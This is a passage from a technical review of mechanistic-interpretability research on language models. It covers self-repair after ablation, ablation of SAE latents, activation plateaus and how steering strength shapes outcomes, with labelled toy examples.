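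McGrath and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in their 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport a player plays. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late MLP blocks normally lower the score of the model's top-scoring token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, but after the removal they lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, the random switching-off of units, so dropout cannot be the general cause of self-repair.

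Later layers responded most predictably when attention layer 23 of 32 was removed. A straight-line fit on that layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the downstream change. A predictable response can still be incomplete. If losses of 1, 2 and 3 units led to responses of 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1, the fit would explain all the variance, but 30% of each loss would remain. At middle layers, the response restored about 70% of the lost logit. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from weaker erasure, and hardly any came from backup attention.

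A toy version of McGrath and colleagues' two mechanisms shows why an ablation alone cannot distinguish them:

| Mechanism | Component writes | Later block writes | Output | Later block writes after removal | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Removing the component leaves the output unchanged in both rows. In the erasure row, this is because the component's contribution never reached the output. The contribution did reach the output in the backup row, but another component replaced it after the removal.

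### Copy suppression and erasing neurons

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one form of erasure. When earlier layers of GPT-2 Small predict a word that has already appeared in the text, an attention head in layer 10 attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, the head suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on web text.

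If an ablation removes the heads that predict the repeated word, the suppressing head has nothing left to suppress. On the indirect-object task, McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x_c) and after it (y_c). Head c's share of the repair is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i), summed over the later heads i.

Two suppressing heads together account for 39%, and backup heads also contribute. While the copying heads are active, they increase the suppressing heads' attention to the name and reduce the backup heads' attention to it. Removing the copying heads therefore weakens the suppression and strengthens the backup copying, and both changes raise the name's score.

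When McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that raises the name's logit from the change passed to the backup heads, most of those heads behaved much as before, so they do not seem to respond mainly to that direction. Editing a single latent may therefore not activate the backup heads that respond when a researcher removes a whole head, because the edit leaves the signal they respond to in place.

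Rushing and Nanda found erasure in individual MLP neurons too. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing the early component also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. In Llama-7B, they removed an attention head just before the last MLP block, which has 11,008 neurons. On over 40% of the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects, the most responsive neuron made up for at least a tenth of the lost effect.

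The neurons responsible for the repair vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The amount of repair also varies, and the correct answer's score sometimes rises after the removal. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of this.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Some repair needs no response from any later block. The final normalisation divides the stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a component often shortens the stream, and dividing by a smaller factor S′ enlarges everything that remains. If no block follows the edit, the change in a logit is

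Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

The first term is the enlargement of the original logit, and the second is the loss from the removal, also enlarged.

Take a final stream of (12, 5), which has length 13, and let the coordinates be the logits of tokens A and B at the original scale. Now remove a component that wrote (2, 0). The stream becomes (10, 5), with length 11.18, so the model enlarges it by 13/11.18 = 1.16:

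| | Logit of A | Logit of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the removal | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| After, with the original factor | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| After, with the new factor | 11.63 | 5.81 | 5.81 |

A's logit falls by only 0.37, although the removed component had contributed 2. The difference between the tokens falls by 1.19, so the repair looks much larger in a single logit than in a comparison. (Researchers often subtract the average logit first, which removes changes shared by every token.)

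Removing a vector v from the stream h shortens the stream only if h · v > ‖v‖²/2. For a latent with value z and a decoder direction d of length 1, this means h · d > z/2. The condition should often hold for an active latent, because the stream usually has a large component along d. Removing a vector that opposes the rest of the stream strongly enough lengthens the stream instead, which makes everything else smaller after normalization.

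Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, again on tokens where it had a large direct effect. Setting the head's output to zero shortened the residual stream on all of these tokens. Replacing the output with its average shortened it on 98.75% of them, and using the output from unrelated text shortened it on 90.66%. Even a small change can matter. With a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the difference between two tokens' logits grows from 10 to 10.2.

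Across models, rescaling offsets an estimated 30% or so of a head's direct effect. This figure is a rough guide, because each token's share had to be capped between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating. Researchers can remove the effect of rescaling from an experiment by holding the final scaling factor at its value from the unedited run.

### The counterweight account

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, later components oppose the signal in proportion to its strength even before ablation. Ablation weakens the signal, so the opposition weakens too, and this weaker opposition looks like a response to damage.

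They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on true and false statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. For each statement, they took the midpoint m between a core neuron's value on that statement and its value on the opposite one, and the difference Δ (the opposite statement's value minus this one's). Setting the neuron to a value v then amounts to a dose

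λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the opposite statement. Setting the neuron to zero can produce very different doses:

| Value on this statement | Value on the opposite statement | Dose when set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 4.2 | 3.8 | −20 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 |

In the first row, zero ablation pushes the neuron beyond its value on the opposite statement. In the second, it strengthens the original signal instead of removing it. In the third, it pushes the neuron far outside the range that either statement produces. Replacing the neuron's value with an average or a value from other text avoids some of these extremes, but the researcher still doesn't control the size of the change.

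The last row resembles many edits to SAE latents. If a latent is active on one prompt and off on a comparison prompt, ablating it gives a dose of −1, whatever its original value. Latents are also usually zero, so the objection to zero ablation is weaker for them than for neurons. However, the edit may still leave a combination of latents that ordinary text never produces.

#### A line or a switch

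To distinguish constant opposition from a backup that switches on, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later direction r supported the correct verdict at several doses. (These directions came from individual neurons and attention heads, not from SAEs.) They replaced r's value with its value on the opposite statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how far the verdict's margin fell. A backup that switches on would contribute a constant amount until the signal became weak enough, then rise. They found something close to a straight line:

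E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

A direction with negative γ_r is a counterweight, which supports the verdict more as the core signal weakens, while a direction with positive γ_r is a relay, which passes the signal on. One Gemma 2 9B neuron's contribution, summed over true and false statements, rose from −2.1 in the undisturbed model to about 1.1 at a dose of −1.

Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65–91% of the variance at the half doses, depending on the model. Directions whose input weights were closely aligned with what the core neurons write tended to have larger slopes, so the coupling is partly visible in the weights before any ablation.

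A counterweight can also look like a dormant backup. If own_r is 2 and γ_r is −2, the direction contributes 0 in the intact model, 2 at a dose of 0 and 4 at a dose of −1. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would see the contribution rise from 0 to 2, as if a backup had switched on.

#### How far the account reaches

The line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, beyond which the response levels off. The main experiments cover a single task with a one-token answer, and the researchers chose directions associated with words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere. They also tested ten heads from the indirect-object task, and seven followed the line, all of them counterweights.

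Rescaling can still matter under this account. It explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked, but their edits replaced the core signal with an opposite one, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream vector. They advise researchers who delete components to keep controlling for normalisation.

Independent evidence shows that layers often oppose each other even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to oppose the previous one's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two contributions have equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first, and the rest of it is perpendicular to the first. When the researchers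 changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

GPT-2 showed no such pattern, so correction between neighbouring layers cannot explain the name-copying case. Layers further apart usually wrote in unrelated or similar directions, although averages over whole layers can hide opposition between individual neurons.

Gong and colleagues provide the best evidence that backup heads compensate for removed ones. They ablated each of the other heads in GPT-2 Small, first with the three name-copying heads present and then with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of only about 0.40. When they removed the copying heads and held the heads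 they had identified at their original outputs, the margin for the correct answer fell sharply, so changes in these heads sustain the answer. But they compared only two states, with the copying heads either present or removed, which is too few to show whether the change is abrupt or linear.

The two accounts differ on whether the model has special machinery for repairing damage, but under both, the same signal remains when a researcher tries to remove a concept.

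### Removing single-token latents

The main evidence on SAE latents comes from Cho, Wu and colleagues' *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026). They studied latents in six models that respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". For the ablations, they chose latents whose decoder directions closely matched one token's embedding. They subtracted each latent's contribution from the residual stream, leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and measured how much that token's logit changed wherever the latent was active.

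The results below cover every layer with an SAE. A layer counts as significant if ablating single-token latents lowered the token's logit more than ablating other latents of similar activation strength. The last column counts the layers where an ablation significantly changed the token's logit-lens reading in at least one later layer.

| Model and SAEs | Significant layers | Median change in logit | Rank kept at the same layer | Layers that affect later ones |
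|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% | 25 of 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% | 25 of 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% | 41 of 42 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% | 24 of 26 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% | 24 of 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% | 10 of 32 |
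| DeepSeek-R1 8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% | 11 of 32 |

The effect was significant in 178 of the 208 layers. It was typically tiny outside Llama 3.1 8B, so significance here shows that the effect had a consistent direction, not that it was large. The test is also narrow, because at the word "triangle" it measures only how strongly the model predicts "triangle" as the next word, and the latent may mainly help predict something else.

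#### Early and late ablations

The effects depended on depth. Cho and colleagues compared the first and last quarters of the layers in the smaller Gemma models, using the change in the logit and a total score for disturbance at later layers:

| Model and SAEs | Logit change, early | Logit change, late | Later disturbance, early | Later disturbance, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 64,000 | 4,000 |
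| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 29,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 400 | 100 |

In Gemma 2 2B, late ablations changed the logit 13 to 30 times as much as early ones. In Gemma 3 1B, they changed it only 3 to 4 times as much. Across the two models, early ablations disturbed later layers 4 to 16 times as much as late ones did.

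This fits with early latents acting through later blocks and late latents acting directly on the output. But both ratios may exaggerate the contrast. The researchers matched activation strengths within a layer but not between layers, so late ablations may have removed longer vectors. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter also has about nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter, so a total over later layers would be larger for early ablations even if each later layer changed by the same amount.

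The rise with depth in Gemma is not a general rule for SAE latents. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average logit drop was largest at layer 1, at 1.828, and had fallen to 0.108 by layer 30. Decoder alignment may explain much of the layer-1 effect. In a separate check at that layer, removing single-token latents lowered the logit by 1.908 on average, while removing the most closely aligned latents of other kinds lowered it by 1.318.

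### What recovery means in these results

Cho and colleagues call the fourth column of the first table "recovery". They read the stream with the logit lens at the edited layer, before and after the ablation, and check whether the token's rank stays within twice its original value. A token that moves from rank 40 to rank 75 passes, and one that moves to rank 90 fails. (A minimum threshold of 5 stops small changes near the top from counting as failures.)

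Cho and colleagues take this reading before any later layer runs, so the 96–98% figures for Llama Scope cannot be evidence of self-repair. Removing the latent left the token's rank at that layer mostly intact. They interpret this as local redundancy, in which other latents carry the same information. The information could also be in the error term, or the latent may have captured only a small part of the token's direction.

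A token ranked in the bottom half of the vocabulary before the edit also passes, whatever the edit removes, because its rank cannot double. High recovery can therefore mean either that the token is still easy to read from the stream or that the logit lens never ranked it highly.

The rank also doesn't always reflect changes at the output. Latents in Llama 3.1 8B had the highest recovery in the table but also by far the largest median drop in the final logit, so a preserved rank is not enough to call them redundant.

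### Matched comparisons between SAE families

Llama Scope and Gemma Scope differ in base model, training data, dictionary width and training method, so we can't attribute the difference in their recovery rates to any one cause. Cho and colleagues made two closer comparisons.

The first comparison used 627 matched pairs of latents for the same token, at the same layer of the same Gemma model. Each pair had one latent from a BatchTopK SAE and one from Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU. Ablating the BatchTopK latent pushed the token down by 278 ranks on average, compared with 196 for the Gemma Scope latent. It also disturbed later layers more, with a score of 15,537 against 8,554. Recovery at the same layer was almost identical, at 67.5% for BatchTopK and 65.6% for Gemma Scope.

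The other comparison used 142 matched tokens at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of the same width. Here JumpReLU did more damage, lowering the token by 311 ranks on average, compared with 200 for TopK. The first comparison found the opposite, so Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function alone cannot explain the difference between families. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because BatchTopK differs from TopK and the second result comes from a single early layer.

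The training method can matter even when the activation function stays the same. At that layer, the other JumpReLU SAE caused a median degradation of about 4.2-fold (2.06 on a log₂ scale), compared with about 1.4-fold (0.51) for Gemma Scope. Cho and colleagues suggest that each ablation is smaller in Gemma Scope because its decoder directions all have length 1. If so, part of the difference between families comes from the size of the edit.

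The choice of measurement matters too. For SAEs of the same width at layer 1, they also report average drops in the logit at different levels of sparsity, without matching tokens:

| SAE | Average number of active latents | Average change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 25 | −0.152 |
| TopK | 50 | −0.094 |
| TopK | 75 | −0.060 |
| TopK | 100 | −0.036 |
| JumpReLU | 14 | −0.041 |
| JumpReLU | 26 | −0.039 |
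| JumpReLU | 95 | −0.043 |

By this measure, removing a TopK latent does more damage than removing a JumpReLU latent at about 25 active latents, the reverse of the matched result for ranks. A TopK SAE with fewer active latents may put more of the activation into each one, so removing one takes more away. This doesn't explain why JumpReLU shows no such trend.

The measured effect of an ablation depends more on the choice of SAE for some tokens than for others. Gemma Scope and BatchTopK gave similar counts of affected later layers for 93% of matched code and mathematics tokens, but for only 29% of function words. For the token "al" at layer 22, ablation lowered the logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. A researcher could therefore find a weak effect with one SAE and a strong effect with another, even though the model's later layers work the same way.

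### Telling duplicates from repair

Two further ablations can help to explain a small effect. One measures the direct effect alone, with all later blocks and the final normalisation factor held at their unedited values. In the other, the researcher ablates the latent together with other latents at the same layer that seem to represent the same thing. Here are three made-up latents whose ordinary ablation lowers a logit by 0.2:

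| Explanation | Ordinary ablation | Later blocks held fixed | Ablated with possible duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent contributes little | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Other latents carry the same information | −0.2 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Later layers compensate | −0.2 | −2 | −0.2 |

Holding later blocks fixed works best for latents near the output, because for an early latent it removes most of the latent's normal influence along with any repair by later layers. The joint ablation depends on finding the duplicates, and it misses any information in the error term.

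If the first test suggests compensation, the researcher can reduce the latent in steps, say to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of its value, and measure what later blocks write at each step. A steady change would fit the counterweight account, while a sudden rise would suggest that a backup has switched on or that the edit has pushed the model outside its normal range. Cho and colleagues compared only intact and fully ablated latents, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

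## Whether later layers damp or magnify an added direction

Later layers may damp or magnify a latent's direction after it is added to the stream, even though the addition removes nothing that a backup head could replace. For example, if an edit changes the stream by 5 units at layer 10, a difference of only 1 unit at the last layer means the layers in between have damped the change, and a difference of 20 means they have magnified it. Researchers have found both effects, sometimes in the same model, and which one occurs depends largely on the size of the initial change.

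### Plateaus and their edges

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 Small towards random directions while keeping their length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. An added perpendicular vector would have to be 84% as long as the activation to turn it that far. Heimersheim and Mendel called this tolerant region around a real activation an activation plateau. They found no such region around artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution.

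Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation to another. They ran a model on two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". They then replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with

A + α(B − A),

where A and B are the two real activations and α runs from 0 to 1. The final activations stayed close to the first prompt's, changed abruptly around the middle, and then stayed close to the second's. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was nearly a straight line, as if both prompts lay in one stable region.

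The jumps grew sharper with training and with model size, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, which matters here because so much of the evidence on SAE steering comes from Gemma. (Later work did find plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.)

The sharpness also depends on where the edit is made. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, repeated the interpolation in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and varied both the layer they changed and the layer they read. Each additional layer between the two flattened the plateaus and steepened the boundary. For the same number of layers, early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

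A made-up rule shows how this can build up. Let x be the position between two activations, and suppose that each layer moves it to 3x² − 2x³:

| Position at the edit | After 2 layers | After 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Four layers damp the difference between starting at 0.2 and starting at 0.3 almost to zero, but magnify the difference between 0.4 and 0.6 fourfold. If real layers behave like this, the effect of an early edit should change more sharply around a threshold strength, while the effect of a late edit should change more gradually with its strength.

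The MLP blocks seem to cause the plateaus. When Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed every attention block's output at its average over the interpolation, the curves hardly changed. When they did the same to the MLP blocks, the plateaus disappeared. The MLPs were also much more sensitive to their inputs at the boundary than on either side of it. Plateaus survived in a version of the model without layer normalisation, so they don't depend on it, although this version started out as an ordinary GPT-2 Large and may have retained some of its behaviour.

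*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) tracked the effect of edits through the layers of diffusion language models, which produce text by refining it over many steps. Probes (small predictors trained on activations) estimated from each layer how far the refinement had progressed. After an edit at layer 6 changed this estimate, the estimates from later layers drifted back, and in the final blocks they almost matched those without the edit. Edits towards extreme values left a lasting difference. The probes measure only this one quantity, so the rest of the residual stream may still have differed.

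#### A case of magnification

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared two changes of length 5.0 at the edited layers, one that rotated the activation and one that changed only its length. By the final layer, the change from rotation had grown to 123.8, or 24.8 times its original length, while the other had grown to 38.9, or 7.8 times.

These figures are absolute distances, so their growth does not necessarily contradict a plateau. If the stream became 50 times longer over the same layers, a change that grew 25 times would have halved relative to it. Comparing the two kinds of change is more informative, and the result fits the earlier point that an edit works mainly by changing the stream's direction.

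How far an added vector turns the activation depends on its angle to the activation as well as its length. If the activation has length 10, a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns it by 27 degrees, while a vector of the same length with a cosine of 0.5 to the activation turns it by only 19 degrees. Two latents added at equal strength can therefore turn the activation by different amounts before any later layer processes it.

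### Why one strength cannot rank layers

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) measured how the effect of steering changes with its strength in eleven language models. They steered with the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, not with SAE latents. At each strength, a judge model checked sampled answers for the intended concept, such as joy or evil. As strength increased, the share of answers with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, almost flat at first, then rising steeply and levelling off. In some cases the curve departed from this shape because punctuation became the most likely next token and the text broke down.

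They also proved what happens at the far end. As the strength α of an added vector v goes to infinity, the logits approach

y = Norm(v) Wᵀ,

where Norm is the final normalisation and W is the matrix that turns the stream into logits. Every block normalises its input, so what it writes stays bounded while αv keeps growing. Eventually the vector swamps both the prompt and anything later layers do in response. Past that point the model gives the same predictions whatever the prompt was.

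An S-shaped curve alone is not evidence that later layers damp small pushes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the shape from a simplified model that has no later layers. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, the wanted one starts 5 logits behind, and each unit of strength raises it by 1. Its probability is 0.7% at strength 0, 5% at strength 2, 50% at strength 5 and 95% at strength 8. The threshold comes from converting logits to probabilities. Testing for damping requires measuring distances between activations, or varying the number of layers between the edit and the measurement, as Shinkle and Heimersheim did.

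For someone choosing a layer, the threshold causes the same problem whatever produces it. Here are made-up success rates for one latent at two layers:

| Strength | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 8% |
| 5 | 60% | 30% |
| 8 | 20%, because the text breaks down | 70% |

A researcher who tested only strength 5 would choose layer 10, but one who tested only strength 2 or 8 would choose layer 20. Matching the relative strength of the edits does not fix this, because the threshold may lie at a different relative strength in each layer.

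In the refusal experiments by Khan and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the coefficient. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, none of the 100 latents raised refusals by ten percentage points at a coefficient of 1, but 87 had done so by a coefficient of 5. A latent's effect at a low coefficient also predicted little about how strongly it had to be added. With a wider SAE at the same layer, the change in refusals at a coefficient of 1 had a rank correlation of only −0.34 with the coefficient the latent eventually needed. When they raised the required increase in refusals from 5 to 20 percentage points, the share of latents that never reached it rose from 3% to 30%. They recommend choosing the range of coefficients separately for each layer.

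A threshold could also explain some edits that seem to do nothing. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen 2.5 7B detect medical emergencies it had missed. They clamped 20 SAE latents at layer 14 to their average value on cases the model had got right, and then to twice that value. Neither edit corrected any of the 79 missed emergencies or spoiled any of the 65 correct detections. Basu and colleagues conclude that later layers compensated for the edits.

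Basu and colleagues did not measure those layers, and the change they made may have been too small. Their SAE had about 1,455 active latents per token, so changing 20 of them may have moved the activation very little. They also trained the SAE on only 400 cases, so it may not have learned useful directions. A different kind of vector at layer 23 of the same model corrected 5 missed emergencies and lost 5 correct detections at strength 1, but corrected 19 and lost 4 at strength 10. If they had tested only the lower strength, they would have found no net benefit with this vector either.

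Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a two-step search that suits such curves. The first step is to find the largest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and has not collapsed onto a few tokens. The second is to search below that limit for the strength that produces the most of the concept with an acceptable reduction in text quality. They also show that the loss in prediction quality grows with the square of the strength near zero, so doubling a small edit makes that loss about four times as large.

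### Are latent directions special?

If later layers suppress small disturbances, they need some way to let useful signals through. One theory starts from superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The concepts' directions must then overlap, so each active concept also adds a little along the directions of many others. To compute with these directions, the model must suppress this interference while still responding to the concepts themselves. If an SAE's decoder directions match those concepts, they should have more effect than arbitrary directions of the same length.

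#### Building activations from latents

An early test used GPT-2 Small. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, pushed real activations at layer 1 towards several kinds of target, in up to 100 steps of length 0.5. They recorded the step at which the final activations changed fastest:

| Target of the push | Average step of fastest change |
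|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41 |
| A mix of latents with matched frequencies and values | 50 |
| A mix that also copies the angles between latents | 43 |
| A random point with the same mean and covariance | 52 |

Mixes of latents resembled real activations only when they reproduced the angles between latents. Part of that advantage arose because the mixes without matched angles lay further from the starting activation. When the researchers measured each push as a fraction of the distance to its target, the difference between the two kinds of mix nearly disappeared.

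They also tested how much disturbance each kind of activation could absorb, and found that real activations had flatter plateaus around them than either kind of mix. Editing many latents at once may therefore produce an activation that decodes to a plausible set of concepts but lies outside the region where the model tolerates small errors.

The experiment covered one layer of one small model. The KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities move, gave a step-shaped curve even for pushes just before the output, where no layers remained to create a plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues therefore relied mainly on distances between activations. Heimersheim, who took part in both GPT-2 studies, later wrote that a better baseline might explain much of the earlier finding that pushes towards real activations had unusually large effects.

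#### Single directions and mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoided some of these problems by comparing two directions with mixtures of the same two. Their main experiment edits Gemma 2 9B at layer 2 and reads the stream at the second-to-last layer, so that almost the whole model can respond. They take an activation a and rotate it by an angle α towards a direction d:

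a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d⊥

Here d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a, rescaled to length 1. The rotation keeps the activation's length constant, so any effect comes from its new direction. The measure is how far the later activation moves from its unedited value, taken as the median over 30 short web prompts.

The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the maximum response of the less responsive one. A single threshold for all pairs did not work, because by one measure the most responsive directions had about 70 times the effect of the least responsive.

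They next rotate towards mixtures of the two directions, cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂, after making d₁ and d₂ perpendicular to each other. If the directions alone break the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂, they fit the breaking angle α for every mixture with

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

This is the equation of a superellipse, which is an ellipse at p = 2 and becomes more rectangular as p grows. At p = 2, a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as either direction alone, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each direction. Above 2, the model responds less to mixtures. If p were infinite, each direction would have its own threshold, and adding the other would not help to reach it.

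Take two equally sensitive directions and mix them evenly, so that α₁ = α₂ and φ is 45 degrees. The equation becomes

sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

With p = 2.4, the right-hand side is 2^0.083, or 1.06, so the mixture must be pushed about 6% further than either direction alone. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 20 degrees, the mixture breaks it at about 21.2 degrees. The push along each direction is then 75% of the push required with that direction alone.

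The table gives the measured exponents, and the last column applies the same calculation to the medians:

| Directions | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 4.6% |
| SAE latents | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 0.3% |
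| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 0.3% |
| PCA | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | −0.5% |

Contrastive directions are differences between average activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches for directions that change later activations as much as possible. The random differences come from pairs of unrelated texts. They are a strict control because they are built like contrastive directions but have no shared concept. PCA finds the directions along which ordinary activations vary most.

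The contrastive result held in six models, for edits at layers 5, 10 and 20, and for vectors added without keeping the length constant. p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2 as the researchers rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones.

The evidence for SAE latents is much narrower. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only the 33 most active latents of one SAE, at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B. Most steering in that model takes place between layers 14 and 32, usually with latents chosen for a concept rather than for how often they are active.

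The lower exponent for SAE latents may mean that they match the model's own directions less closely than contrastive directions do. In a small artificial network with known true directions, the true directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6. But that network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so these values cannot be used to calculate how closely an SAE's latents match a model's directions.

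An exponent above 2 also doesn't prove that the model corrects errors. Plateaus might come from a general robustness learned in training, or from a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards ordinary ones. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with a high p found some that did not otherwise behave like concepts.

The exponent p has limited use for choosing where to edit. Its calculation divides out each direction's own breaking angle, so p doesn't measure how wide a plateau is or show whether layer 10 has a lower threshold than layer 20. It does suggest an advantage to concentrating a push of fixed length on one latent instead of dividing it between two, but for the SAE latents tested this is only about 3%, far less than the differences in sensitivity between directions.

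### When the model returns to the topic

The experiments so far track an added direction through a single forward pass. In a longer answer, the steered text the model has already generated also becomes part of its input. This feedback helped last-layer edits induce a reasoning strategy, but it can also counteract an edit.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and academic subjects while adding an unrelated SAE latent's direction at every generated token. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while the added direction came from a latent for body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The direction was still being added during the new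 answer, which contained a stray reference to optics.

A judge model split each response into attempts wherever the text explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. In Llama 3.3 70B, 7.4% of responses contained more than one attempt, and in 3.8% the last attempt scored higher than the first. McKenzie and colleagues call such recovery endogenous steering resistance. The rate was below 1% in the other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses started again. The count excludes responses that returned to the topic without explicitly starting again, so the smaller models may recover more often than measured.

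Recovery was most common when the edit was just below the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Weaker edits gave the model little to correct, and stronger ones made the text too repetitive for a correction to succeed. Using one strength for all latents hid much of the effect, with at most 2.7% of responses containing a second attempt, compared with 7.4% when the researchers set the strength separately for each latent.

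#### The 26 associated latents

McKenzie and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model by comparing questions paired with their own answers to questions paired with answers to other questions. They found 26 latents whose activity differed. Ablating all 26 during steering reduced the share of responses with several attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. The average score of first attempts hardly changed (26.3 without ablation and 27.4 with it), so the ablation did not simply weaken the steering.

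Ablating random latents with similar activity gave a recovery rate of 4.2%, slightly higher than without any ablation. On 20 new questions, ablating the associated latents reduced recovery by 30% to 45%, so they contribute to recovery, but most recoveries still happened without them.

What the latents do is less clear. About half were more active on irrelevant answers, as expected if they detect irrelevant text, but the rest were more active on relevant ones. Ablating either half reduced recovery by a similar amount.

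#### Reading its own text

The model may not need to detect the added direction to restart its answer. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering makes both restarting and recovering harder.

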